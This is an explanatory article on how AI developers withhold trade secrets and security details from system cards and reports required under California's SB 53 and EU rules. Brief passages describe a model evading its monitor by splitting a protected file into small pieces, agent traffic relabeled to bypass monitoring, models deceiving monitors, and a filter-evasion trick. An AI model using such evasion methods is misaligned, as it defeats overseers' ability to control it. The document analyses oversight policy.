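# Redaction of trade secrets and security-sensitive content in legally required AI model reports

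## Model reports and the reasons for withholding parts of them

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish long reports on what each new model can do, how they tested it and what they did to stop it from causing harm. They began doing this voluntarily. Laws in California, New York and Illinois, and the European Union's AI Act with its code of practice, now require much of this reporting, and all of them let developers withhold trade secrets and details that would endanger security. Some such permission is hard to avoid, since rivals and attackers can read public reports too. It is also easy to abuse, because the people most likely to object to a deletion usually cannot see what the developer deleted.

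### The documents and their readers

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that takes a great deal of data and computing power to build and can then support many different applications. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which academics wrote at the request of California's governor, uses "frontier models" to mean the most capable foundation models. The state's statute, SB 53, sets the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning, according to AGORA's plain-text copy of the law, *California SB 53* (2025). Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would take about 116 days to reach that threshold. The law places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

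The best-known document is the system card, or model card, which a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, runs to more than 200 pages. It opens with a short description of the training data, then covers tests of whether the model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, whether it could speed up AI research, how well it breaks into computer systems, and how often it misleads users or evades its monitors. Later chapters cover the model's welfare and its scores in coding, science and office work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a similar core, with sections on biological, cybersecurity and self-improvement capabilities, safeguards, and the company's internal use of the model.

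A frontier AI framework is the standing policy behind the cards. The developer uses it to set out which capabilities it would regard as dangerous, what it will do when a model reaches them, how it guards the model's weights (the trained numbers that make the model work), and who inside the company checks all this. Anthropic has two such documents, its Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate compliance framework for California's law and the EU code.

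SB 53 also requires a transparency report when a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report is brief and gives the model's release date, languages, intended uses, and restrictions, along with a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains these items counts as the report, so one document can include both voluntary and required disclosures. In Europe, developers that have signed the code of practice send a Model Report to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, before they put a model with systemic risk on the market.

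The public documents have many kinds of readers. Bommasani and colleagues argue for publishing the information rather than disclosing it only to officials, partly because citizens, journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to notice a technology's harms. Governments use the same information when they buy AI systems, write policy or enforce the law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, works through a new model card chapter by chapter, as he has for many earlier ones. Free Systems' *Model Cards* turns the cards into a set of trading cards so that people can compare developers and look for gaps in their reporting. Competitors also read the documents, and AI models may too. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, warn that a misaligned model could use a published account of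 its safeguards to get around them.

### What counts as a trade secret

Under the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), almost any information, whether financial, business, scientific, technical, economic or engineering, can be a trade secret, however it is stored, if it meets tests of secrecy, value and protection. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for federal criminal trials in the western states, treats these as separate elements, all of which must hold. The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive, *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), has nearly the same structure.

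| Element | US federal law | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Others who could profit from the information neither generally know it nor can readily find it out by proper means | People in the circles that normally deal with such information neither generally know it nor have ready access to it, as a body or in its exact configuration |
| Value | The information has independent economic value, actual or potential, because it is secret | The information has commercial value because it is secret |
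| Protection | The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret | The person lawfully in control of it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret |

Under both systems, secrecy depends on what people in the trade know, not what the general public knows. (The American text referred to "the public" until Congress changed it in 2016.) If every large AI laboratory already uses a certain training trick, it is not a secret, even if hardly anyone outside the laboratories has heard of it. A developer that combines well-known published techniques in a novel way may own a secret in the combination. This does not give the developer a monopoly, because a rival that works out the same recipe independently or by reverse engineering has done nothing improper.

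Commercial value can be merely potential, so a wide range of information can meet this requirement. According to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the EU directive on trade secrets, information has commercial value if losing it would damage its holder's technical potential, finances, strategic position or ability to compete. Trivial information does not qualify, nor do the ordinary skills that employees gain at work. The protection requirement depends mostly on what the holder does. A developer that limits access to a method and binds its staff to confidentiality probably meets it, while one whose engineers explain the method at a conference does not.

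*New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025), a legal analysis of four state bills before any was final, describes what can count as a trade secret in AI. Model weights and algorithms are the obvious examples, but a model's architecture, training data and computing power can also qualify, as can a company's research ideas and its knowledge that some approach failed. A training method is therefore a clear case. Compute figures are almost as clear, because a shift of computing power toward internal use could show competitors what a company is prioritizing.

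Redacting evaluation protocols is more troubling, since the reports exist largely to describe them. Hattingh imagines a developer with a new and very efficient safety test that any rival could copy once it knew the basic premise. That developer could redact the whole procedure and still comply fully with the law. Even the fact that a company has reached, or is pursuing, a certain capability can be a trade secret if the company treats it as one and would lose its competitive edge by revealing it. An unannounced capability may be the most useful thing for the public to know about when judging risk.

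Embarrassing results are a borderline case. Suppose a developer finds that its model often deceives the software that monitors it. The finding teaches a competitor little about how to build anything, which counts against calling it a trade secret. But a competitor could use it to win customers, and a European lawyer might point to the harm to "business or financial interests" that the recitals mention. That argument looks weak, though not absurd. According to Hattingh, a company often learns whether something was a trade secret only when a court decides, and until then it has every incentive to assume that it was. Labeling information a trade secret or a security risk when it does not meet the test is usually called overclaiming. Hattingh's precedents for ambitious claims include the chemicals in fracking fluid, the ingredients of cigarettes and the workplace diversity figures of listed companies.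 The U.S. Department of Justice's *18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Three*, an archived page of its criminal law manual, calls the federal definition "very broad".

Trade secret law does not by itself excuse anyone from reporting. It protects owners against theft and misuse, and the recitals of the European Union's trade secret law leave intact any rule that makes a company disclose its secrets to the public or authorities. A developer's right to withhold therefore has to come from the reporting law. American legislators have a constitutional reason to grant that right, because courts treat trade secrets as property and the Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court applied that rule to pesticide data. It held that Monsanto had a claim over data it submitted under a promise of confidentiality, but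 not over data it submitted later, when no such promise existed. Hattingh argues that early AI statutes matter for later ones, because a law that always defers to trade secrets may create an expectation of secrecy that a company could use as grounds to sue in the future.

### The other grounds

Besides trade secrets, SB 53 lists cybersecurity, public safety, national security and compliance with other laws as grounds for withholding information. These grounds protect safety or legal compliance rather than the developer's income.

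Cybersecurity here means the security of the developer's own systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper on placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, gives an example. METR, an independent organization that tests frontier models, examined Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents and found that changing one setting relabeled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed monitoring altogether. Publishing that finding before the flaw was fixed would show others how to evade the monitoring. Not all safety information carries this risk. The paper on internal deployments distinguishes alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves and seldom reveal a weakness, from safeguards such as monitors and filters, where a detailed description can show an attacker what to avoid.

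Public safety is a reason to withhold details that would help someone hurt third parties, such as the prompt that got a model to explain a step in making a pathogen, or the exact steps where the model helped most. Bommasani and colleagues think developers can publish general facts about such risks without harm, particularly where other models have already shown them. They think developers should treat specific vulnerabilities as computer security researchers do, by warning those who can fix the flaw before telling everyone else. They reject the idea that hiding flaws is in itself a defense.

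National security overlaps with public safety, but it is the state's interest, and a company may be poorly placed to judge it alone. A clear example would be a test that a government laboratory built from classified knowledge of nuclear weapons. Other laws can also require withholding. Privacy rules, for instance, can forbid a developer to publish a transcript that contains a user's personal data, even if the transcript is otherwise harmless.

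When no statute applies, developers set their own grounds for withholding, and these tend to be looser than statutory ones. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), reserves the right to redact or summarize published results where necessary, "such as to protect intellectual property or safety". The words "such as" leave room for other grounds. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that a company hosting outside evaluators could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or third-party confidential material from their report, but never a finding merely because it is unfavorable. "Commercially sensitive" covers more than "trade secret", but the rule against redacting unfavorable findings matters because bad publicity is an obvious motive for withholding and no statute recognizes it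 as a ground.

### Four ways to withhold

A hypothetical example shows how much the meaning of a test result can depend on the method. A developer has built a filter to stop its model from answering questions about growing dangerous viruses. Testers make 200 attempts to get past it, and the filter stops 188. The other 12 all disguise the question as a laboratory stock list, a trick that has worked every time the testers tried it.

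The developer can make a marked redaction by publishing, "The filter stopped 188 of 200 attempts. The other 12 all used one method, which succeeded every time: [removed: description of the method; public safety]." Readers, including would-be attackers, learn that one method reliably defeats the filter, but not what that method is.

An omission leaves no sign in the report. The developer writes "The filter stopped 188 of 200 attempts" without disclosing that a single method always gets past the filter. The sentence is true, but most readers will take the 12 failures for scattered slips in a filter that works 94% of the time. The omitted fact is material, meaning that it bears on whether the report's conclusion holds. The stock list is probably not material for most readers, and a careful developer could have withheld it while still disclosing that a single method always works.

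When a developer summarizes evidence, it replaces that evidence with its own judgment, as in "The filter blocked the great majority of attempts, and we consider the remaining risk low." Readers can guess that the sentence is based on figures, but they cannot tell which figures or whether they would draw the same conclusion from them.

Finally, the developer can file confidentially, sending the complete account, including the stock list, to a public authority and telling the public little or nothing. California already uses confidential filing for the periodic summaries in which large developers report on catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and it exempts these summaries from the state's public records law. Charnock and colleagues similarly recommend giving the public a general account of internal deployments and sending the sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators.

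A marked redaction is the easiest for a reader to dispute, because the developer has shown where text is missing and given a reason that may be wrong. A security researcher could answer that the stock-list trick has been on public forums for months, so hiding it protects nobody. A journalist could ask why the same company printed a comparable method in its previous card. An official with the power to demand the unredacted version would know which passage to ask for. A summary is much harder to criticize, since the developer can reply that every summary leaves things out. After a confidential filing, it is up to the authority that holds the text to dispute it, and outsiders must trust that authority to have read the file and to object where it should.

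A reader must discover an omission before challenging it, perhaps through a whistleblower or an older version of the document. *Silent Revision* (2026) tests the second route by comparing successive versions of developers' safety frameworks. It found that readers could not identify two-thirds of the material changes from the developer's own account of the revision, and that these changes tended to loosen the rules. Only a line-by-line comparison revealed them. The paper does not treat silence as proof of concealment, and its method cannot reveal text that was left out of every published version.

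A report can mark some redactions and not others, as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) does. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for this assessment of their internal AI agents, and each could redact or anonymize what concerned it. METR flagged a removal only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledges that some interesting supporting detail was removed without a note. Readers therefore have a general assurance from someone who saw the material, which is much better than none, but they cannot contest particular cuts. Charnock, Williams and colleagues want evaluators to keep control of their text and to state whether each report's redactions affect its conclusions.

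Even when a redaction is well marked, its stated reason may be plausible but false, and readers who cannot see the text often cannot tell. Hattingh criticized the 2025 bills because, without a procedure for testing such claims, the law in effect presumes them valid. Developers also have wide freedom over what they write in the first place. A rule about marking deletions applies only to text that was in the document, so a company that expects a dispute over a paragraph can write a vaguer one and have nothing to mark.

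## What voluntary system cards leave out

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, no American law specified what it had to publish about the model. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the model's construction in two sentences. GPT-4 is a Transformer, the standard design for language models, which OpenAI trained on public and licensed data to predict the next piece of text and then adjusted using human feedback. The report states that it gives no further details of the architecture (including the model's size), hardware, training compute, dataset or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

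OpenAI's list of omitted subjects resembles one very large marked redaction. Readers know which subjects are missing, but OpenAI gave the same two reasons, competition and safety, for the whole list. Competition is a believable reason to hide a training method. Safety is a less obvious reason to hide the type of chip, and a reader who wanted to dispute it could not tell whether OpenAI was relying on it. The company also planned to give more details to unnamed third parties, who would advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

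A chart in the GPT-4 Technical Report plots the performance of GPT-4 and several smaller models against training compute, the number of calculations used to train each one. OpenAI set GPT-4's compute to 1 and expressed the rest as fractions of it. Readers can see that the company predicted GPT-4's performance from models that used as little as a ten-thousandth of the compute, but they can't tell how much compute GPT-4 used.

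OpenAI was more open about its tests. Some exam questions had appeared in the training data, so it ran each exam again without them and reported the lower of the two scores. It also said that parts of BIG-bench, a public collection of test questions, had been included in the training data by mistake, and it dropped those results. Critics focused on what OpenAI refused to disclose. In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani pointed out that a company with "open" in its name had plainly stated it would not be transparent.

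### Cards from 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) runs to about 28,000 words by Free Systems' count, yet it contains no more information about how OpenAI built the model than the GPT-4 report did. In the card's only sentence on training data, OpenAI says it used "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. The next paragraph explains in general terms how its reasoning models learn to think before they answer. Neither passage includes the model's size or compute, or a note that anything is missing.

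The Astra card omits architecture and compute without saying so, whereas the GPT-4 report openly refused to disclose them. The difference matters even though specialists already know that OpenAI keeps these details secret. In 2023, Bommasani could criticize OpenAI by quoting its own refusal, but a critic of the Astra card has no such statement to quote. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has not changed this because it does not require companies to disclose architecture or compute.

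Anthropic's cards are longer still. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) puts the June 2026 card for those models at 319 pages. Even so, *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count (the number of weights), architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Anthropic's cards open with a short description of the data, but this is evidently not enough for an outside reader to count the data as disclosed.

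Google's April 2025 card for Gemini 2.5 Pro named the kinds of training data (web pages, code, images, audio and video) and the company's own chips as the hardware, but gave no amounts for either. xAI's August 2025 card for Grok 4 also listed broad sources, including public internet data and data from users and contractors. Meta's card for Llama 4, whose weights anyone could download, disclosed more, giving the chip-hours used in the main training run and the approximate amount of training data.

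Developers have released some models before their system cards, or without one. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March 2025 and published its card about three weeks later. xAI published the card for Grok 4 about six weeks after releasing the model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and declined to write a system card, saying GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. That judgment may have been reasonable, but outsiders had no test results with which to check it.

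The better developers now record changes to their published cards. Two days after releasing Fable 5, Anthropic published a list of corrections, one of which fixed a wrong setting in its description of a test. OpenAI's log for the Astra card lists corrections to some health scores and the removal of a comparison chart "to reduce confusion". Because the removal was logged, readers who doubt that reason know to look for an archived copy. This is better than the unannounced revisions that researchers found in developers' safety frameworks.

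### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most systematic measure of these gaps is an index that researchers at Stanford and other universities have run since 2023. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data, labor and compute; 30 cover the model itself, including its tests and safeguards; and 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules. A company earns a point for each indicator on which it has disclosed enough information.

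The team asked companies to submit reports on their own practices. Six of the 13, including Anthropic and xAI, did not, so the researchers used AI agents to search for public information and checked each item by hand. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the first edition's 37. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney, an image-generation company, scored 14. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36. Meta's score fell by 29 points in a year, to half its previous level. OpenAI's fell by 14, Google's by 6 and Anthropic's by 5.

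Part of the fall in scores comes from changes in the assessment. According to the project's own page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team added indicators and made several existing ones stricter. It also scored four companies for the first time, two of which tied for last place. Companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher, so a low score may reflect unwillingness to prepare a report as well as a wish to withhold information. But some of the decline reflects reduced disclosure. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

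Wan and colleagues found that companies disclose least about training data, training compute, how people use their models and the effects of that use. Companies disclose more about testing, and most publish plenty of results, but they often explain little about their methods and omit details an outsider would need to repeat the tests. Only some allow outside evaluators to examine a model before release. None adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with its test questions, though OpenAI was fairly forthcoming about this in 2023. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), developers of frontier models also rarely report results on tests of responsible AI, which includes fairness and privacy.

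### Tests for dangerous capabilities

By contrast, when developers report tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon or attack computer systems, they publish a good deal about their methods. When they withhold something, they often say so and explain why.

The Astra card has a full chapter of such tests. OpenAI describes one on virology in enough detail that a reader could dispute almost any step. It gives the number of questions (322), the authors' qualifications, the rule for awarding credit and the average score of 36 human experts (22.1%). OpenAI treats 31% as a warning level. Astra scored 55.78%, or 63.11% if its refusals count as successes.

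OpenAI withholds the details of the three scenarios it uses to test its safeguards. Each involves a different pathogen and type of attacker, and OpenAI says the details "may pose information hazards", meaning that knowing them could help someone cause harm. It did show them to "select trusted third parties" for comment. More significantly, the card's account of the safeguards is a summary of an internal report, from which OpenAI has removed information that attackers might use. OpenAI's advisers and leaders relied on the internal report when they decided that the safeguards were good enough for release. The public therefore has the conclusion and an outline of the evidence, and must trust that the missing parts do not weaken the conclusion.

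Two groups have tried to set rules for this kind of reporting, one by listing what developers should include and the other by sorting information according to who should see it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard proposed by McCaslin and colleagues, takes the first approach for reports on chemical and biological tests. Its 28 criteria fall into six categories, which cover the threat a test relates to, how the testers built and graded it, how they drew out the model's abilities, the model's scores, a baseline for comparison, and the developer's conclusions. It also includes "gold standard" examples. McCaslin and colleagues wrote the standard because existing reports often lacked the information a third party would need to vouch for a test's quality.

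*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the checklist to three of the more detailed reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three predate the standard, so the results describe common practice more than compliance. Each report had useful details that the others lacked, but all three were weak on examples of the test material and on elicitation, the steps testers take to get a model's best performance. If a model answers 20% of questions correctly on a single try, and 50% with a search tool and ten tries, a report that gives only the first figure, without the conditions, makes the model look much safer than it is.

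The second set of rules comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, published in March 2025, sorts information about biological safety tests by how widely a developer should share it.

| Audience | What the Forum would share with it |
|---|---|
| Public | The research question, an outline of the method, the models tested, the human participants' expertise, an example question without hazardous details, the main findings and the study's limitations |
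| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation of results, and how testers enhanced the model's abilities |
| The developer and others directly responsible for the risk, including some government agencies | Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private datasets |

The Forum wants developers to publish an example question, with details such as a virus's name removed, so the lack of examples in the 2025 reports is hard to defend under its members' own rules. It puts the details of elicitation in the second tier, because a description of how testers improved a model's performance could help someone misuse the model. The Forum concedes in a footnote that many experts want those details public and that it could not reach consensus. As a compromise, it suggests publishing rough measures,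 such as the hours spent on elicitation.

The Forum's reasons for withholding information mix safety with business. It wants developers to keep the training data for biological tests private because of misuse risks, unwelcome attention and "proprietary concerns", and it would keep some test methods from the public simply because they are proprietary. When a card cites an "information hazard", readers cannot know whether commercial interest also played a part. The Forum handles vulnerabilities better, suggesting that developers could share them more widely after fixing them or after a set period, such as 12 months.

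The right tier of disclosure can depend on the result. Some of the experts the Forum consulted argue that a developer should publish more when it claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If the model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers might publish little beyond the overall risk level. This makes sense because a company has little motive to exaggerate the danger of its own product, so readers mostly need to check the reassuring claims. But a developer that releases a dangerous model makes a new reassuring claim, that its safeguards will hold, and OpenAI cut the evidence for that claim from the Astra card.

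In cybersecurity the reasons for withholding are more specific. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra broke 10 of 22 software targets. All but one of the flaws were unknown to the software's makers, so OpenAI does not name the products while it reports the problems to them. In another exercise, Astra took 29 hours to break a version of a widely used browser that lacked some of the normal protections, and 12 more to adapt the attack to the official release. OpenAI discloses these times and acknowledges that the first target was easier, but it withholds product names, detailed configurations and the workings of the attacks because some systems may remain unpatched. That reason no longer applies once the makers fix the flaws, but OpenAI does not say whether it will publish the details then.

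A developer may not see the full results when its model is tested for nuclear weapons risks. Anthropic wrote in its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 that it does not run these tests itself. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, assesses the models and gives the company only high-level results and guidance, to protect sensitive nuclear information. Anthropic does not publish those results. Because the government is withholding the details, the claim that they are dangerous does not depend on the company's word. OpenAI's conclusions about Astra cover biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but include no nuclear category.

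Results of government testing sometimes reach the public. The Astra card includes the UK AI Security Institute's findings on how well people could follow the model's reasoning. It also includes the institute's statement that it ran short of time, could not complete its tests of the model working as an agent, and makes no claim about the overall question. If the card had left out those limits, readers might have mistaken a partial check for an official endorsement.

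### The dispute over silence

Developers can argue that disclosure helps rivals and attackers, and that showing sensitive material to trusted outsiders provides the benefits of scrutiny without the danger. The argument about attackers is strong for an unpatched browser flaw or a detailed plan for using a pathogen, but weak for total training compute, which would not help anyone carry out an attack. Rivals could still learn from the compute figure. If a company matched a competitor's model with half the compute, the competitor would know that a better method existed and was worth looking for.

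Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, argues that companies should publish the total compute behind their models. In her view, if more compute drives most AI progress, the pace depends on how long it takes to build chip factories, data centers and power supplies. If better methods drive most of it, progress could be much faster, and governments would have less time to prepare. Outsiders cannot tell which is the case. No company has reported the compute for any of the leading models on Ritchie's timeline, and estimates by the research group Epoch AI can be wrong by a factor of 30. A model estimated at 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law, could therefore have used anywhere from about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27. Almost none of the past year's leading models has even an estimate.

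Ritchie notes that companies must already know these numbers for regulatory purposes and could publish them in a day. Kevin Lacker objected in the comments that companies count operations differently and that operations on old and new chips are not equivalent. That is true, but differences in counting would have to be enormous to matter next to a 30-fold uncertainty. The industry has also worked on the problem. The Frontier Model Forum issued a brief on measuring training compute in May 2024.

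Sharing details with trusted outsiders only partly makes up for leaving them out of public reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* acknowledges that several developers give many details of their tests to bodies such as national AI safety institutes, but argues for making more of them public so that a wider range of experts can find mistakes and suggest better methods. OpenAI chose who saw its biological scenarios, and a virologist who suspected the company of overstating the hazard would have no right to see them.

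IBM's score of 95 is evidence against the view that competition rules out openness. Wan and colleagues report that IBM disclosed six items that no other company did, and that the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. The evidence is not decisive, because IBM is not racing OpenAI or Google to build the most capable model, and the GPT-4 report's argument was about that race. But it shows that some customers reward disclosure, or at least do not penalize it. The Index suggests that the large frontier companies want to avoid a very low rank and gain little from a high one, which would explain why they cluster in the middle. It also suggests that market forces are unlikely to bring improvement on many of the most opaque subjects. Bommasani and colleagues describe "systemic opacity in key areas", including data acquisition and testing before release, and recommend that governments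 require companies to publish information and provide ways to verify it independently.

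## The redaction clause in California's SB 53

California's SB 53 does more to require publication than to provide ways to verify what companies publish. The law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, requires large developers to publish a frontier AI framework and a transparency report for each new model. Subdivision (f) of section 22757.12 of the Business and Professions Code lets them redact these documents on five grounds if they describe and justify the redactions. The clause gives nobody outside the company a right to see the redacted text.

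### The wording

The redaction clause in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies when a developer publishes documents "to comply with this section". Those documents are the framework, any materially changed framework with the reasons for the change, and the transparency report. The clause does not cover anything a developer sends to the state without publishing it.

The clause is harder to apply to system cards that double as transparency reports, because most of a 200-page card is voluntary. A company could argue that only the required items are published "to comply", so it can cut a passage from a voluntary chapter without marking the gap. A critic would reply that the clause covers redactions to "documents", and that a card is a single document. The critic's reading seems to fit the words better, but the Act does not settle the point.

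A redaction must be "necessary to protect" one of the listed interests, which is a stricter test than "useful" or "reasonable". If one sentence in a paragraph would show an attacker how to reach the model's weights, the developer may cut that sentence but not the harmless rest. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) also reads the clause narrowly and tells companies they may redact "only as necessary". The Act sets no standard for necessity, such as how likely the harm must be or how much a rival must stand to gain. The developer first decides what is necessary, and its decision stands unless the Attorney General challenges it.

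Two of the five grounds, trade secrets and cybersecurity, cover only the developer's interests. If a model finds a flaw in another company's browser, the cybersecurity ground would not apply, so the developer would have to cite public safety to redact the flaw. The national security ground covers only the United States, so a developer that wanted to protect a secret British government test would also have to cite public safety. The last ground is compliance with "any federal or state law", which leaves out European privacy rules. The Act does not define public safety, national security or trade secrets, so a dispute over a redaction could begin with an argument over which definition applies.

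A developer that redacts must describe the "character and justification" of the redaction in the published version. The character is presumably the kind of information removed, and the justification is the ground for removing it and the reason that ground applies. A note that reads "[removed: trade secret]" gives the ground but barely describes the information. Hattingh points out that the draft had no rules for what makes a justification sufficient, and the enacted text has none either. It is also unclear whether a developer must explain each redaction or can cover several with one general note, although the singular "the redaction" suggests that each needs its own explanation.

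A developer must describe a redaction only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". Without that limit, an honest description could reveal the secret. Suppose a company has an unannounced method for training models on far less data. Competitors would learn what to look for from the note "[removed: a method for training on a tenth of the usual data]", but not from "[removed: part of our training method; trade secret]". In most cases a company can publish at least the second kind of note. But a company might claim that any visible gap would be revealing, for instance in a passage on how it protects its weights, and read the limit as permission to leave no mark at all. That reading would defeat the purpose of the duty, and outsiders would have trouble detecting it.

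Finally, the developer must keep "the unredacted information for five years". The Act does not give a starting date, though the publication date is the obvious one. Senator Scott Wiener's earlier bill, *SB 1047*, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a developer to keep the full safety protocol for as long as the model was available, plus five years. Under SB 53, the duty could end while people are still using the model.

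### Missing procedures

SB 1047 would also have given the Attorney General access to the unredacted protocol. SB 53 does not require a developer to file the full text with the state or hand it over on request. Hattingh compared the 2025 bills in California, New York, Michigan and Illinois and found that only California's did not let the Attorney General request the full text.

The Act does not require any office to approve a redaction before publication or review it afterward. It sets no deadline for the state to object to a redaction or for the developer to answer an objection. Redactions also do not expire. If a developer redacts a description of a security flaw and later fixes the flaw, the Act does not require it to restore the text.

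Members of the public can complain about a redaction but cannot sue over it, because only the Attorney General can seek a penalty. Penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that redacted too much would face none under the Act. This matters little in practice because smaller developers must publish only basic facts such as the release date and supported languages.

The clause has no public-interest exception either. A developer may withhold a genuine trade secret even if it is the only fact that would show readers a model is dangerous. By contrast, according to Hattingh, California's Public Resources Code exempts certain health and safety data from trade secret protection.

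Whistleblowers are the nearest substitute for outside access. The Act protects employees from retaliation if they are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents and go to the Attorney General with reasonable cause to believe that their employer has violated the Act. An employee who had read the full text could therefore report that a supposed trade secret was only an embarrassing test result. The protection does not cover contractors, even though outside testers may have read the same text.

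### Summaries instead of redactions

The clause's main weakness may be that developers seldom need it. A large developer only has to include "summaries" of its risk assessments and their results in its transparency report, so it can leave out details without redacting anything.

An invented paragraph from a company's internal risk assessment shows the difference:

> We told the model to copy a protected file in 60 trials, and our monitor caught 51 of the attempts. In eight of the nine misses, the model had split the file into pieces too small for the monitor to scan. We have not yet fixed this. The model has never tried to copy a protected file in ordinary use, and we rate the risk as low.

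If the company publishes the paragraph with a marked redaction, it might look like this:

> We told the model to copy a protected file in 60 trials, and our monitor caught 51 of the attempts. In eight of the nine misses, the model [removed: one method of evading the monitor; withheld for our cybersecurity until we repair the flaw]. We have not yet fixed this. The model has never tried to copy a protected file in ordinary use, and we rate the risk as low.

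It could also publish a summary:

> We tested our monitoring of the model. The monitor caught most attempts to copy protected files, and we rate the risk as low.

Readers of the redacted version know that the monitor misses 15% of attempts, that a single method explains nearly all the misses and that the company has not yet fixed the flaw. They can ask in six months whether it has. The company must keep the removed words for five years and be ready to justify removing them. It could do so easily here, but it would have more trouble if it had replaced the whole paragraph with "[removed: one test result; cybersecurity]", because the figure of 51 out of 60 would not help anyone evade the monitor.

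The summary probably complies with the Act too. It contains no redactions, so the company has nothing to describe or justify, and the clause does not require the company to keep the longer paragraph. A reader would have no reason to suspect an unfixed flaw.

The Attorney General could still argue that the summary is misleading. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and "we rate the risk as low" might qualify when the company knows of an unrepaired flaw in its monitoring. But the ban does not apply to statements that were made in good faith and were "reasonable under the circumstances". The company would cite the model's clean record in ordinary use and the danger of publicizing the flaw. Sincerity alone would not be enough, but this defense could well succeed.

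The good-faith exemption covers only misleading statements, so the text gives no equivalent protection to a developer that makes an unnecessary redaction in good faith. A cautious lawyer comparing the two versions would therefore see more legal risk in the redacted paragraph, even though it is much more informative. Companies may still prefer that version because they want readers to trust them, but the Act gives them little reason to choose it.

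Large developers report risks from internal use of their own models separately, by sending summaries of their assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the California Public Records Act. SB 53 lets officials pass incident reports and whistleblower reports on to the Legislature, the Governor and other agencies, but that permission does not cover the internal-use summaries. The office's yearly public report, due from 2027, covers only incidents. The redaction clause does not apply to the internal-use filings, but because these are also summaries, the developer decides how much detail to include.

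### The drafting from July to September 2025

SB 53 began as a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Wiener added the reporting requirements in July 2025 and promised in his press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, that companies would publish their protocols and risk evaluations "in redacted form to protect intellectual property". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on July 16, reproduces the bill with the amendments that Wiener had accepted. The redaction clause in that version became law with one change, from "large developer" to "frontier developer", which extended the clause to smaller companies.

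The July text of SB 53 already permitted the redaction of trade secrets, although San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* lists that permission among the ways the final law was weaker. The changes were to the rest of the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second *SB 53* analysis (2025), for a hearing on September 11.

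| Subject | July text, as amended in committee | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Developer describes its practices "in specific detail" | Developer describes how it "approaches" each subject |
| Release report | Results, why the evidence supports them, the reasons for release and the limits of the tests | Summaries of the assessments and results |
| Internal-use assessments | Developer publishes them on its website | Developer sends summaries to the state in confidence |
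| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030, with access to all materials produced to comply with the Act | None |
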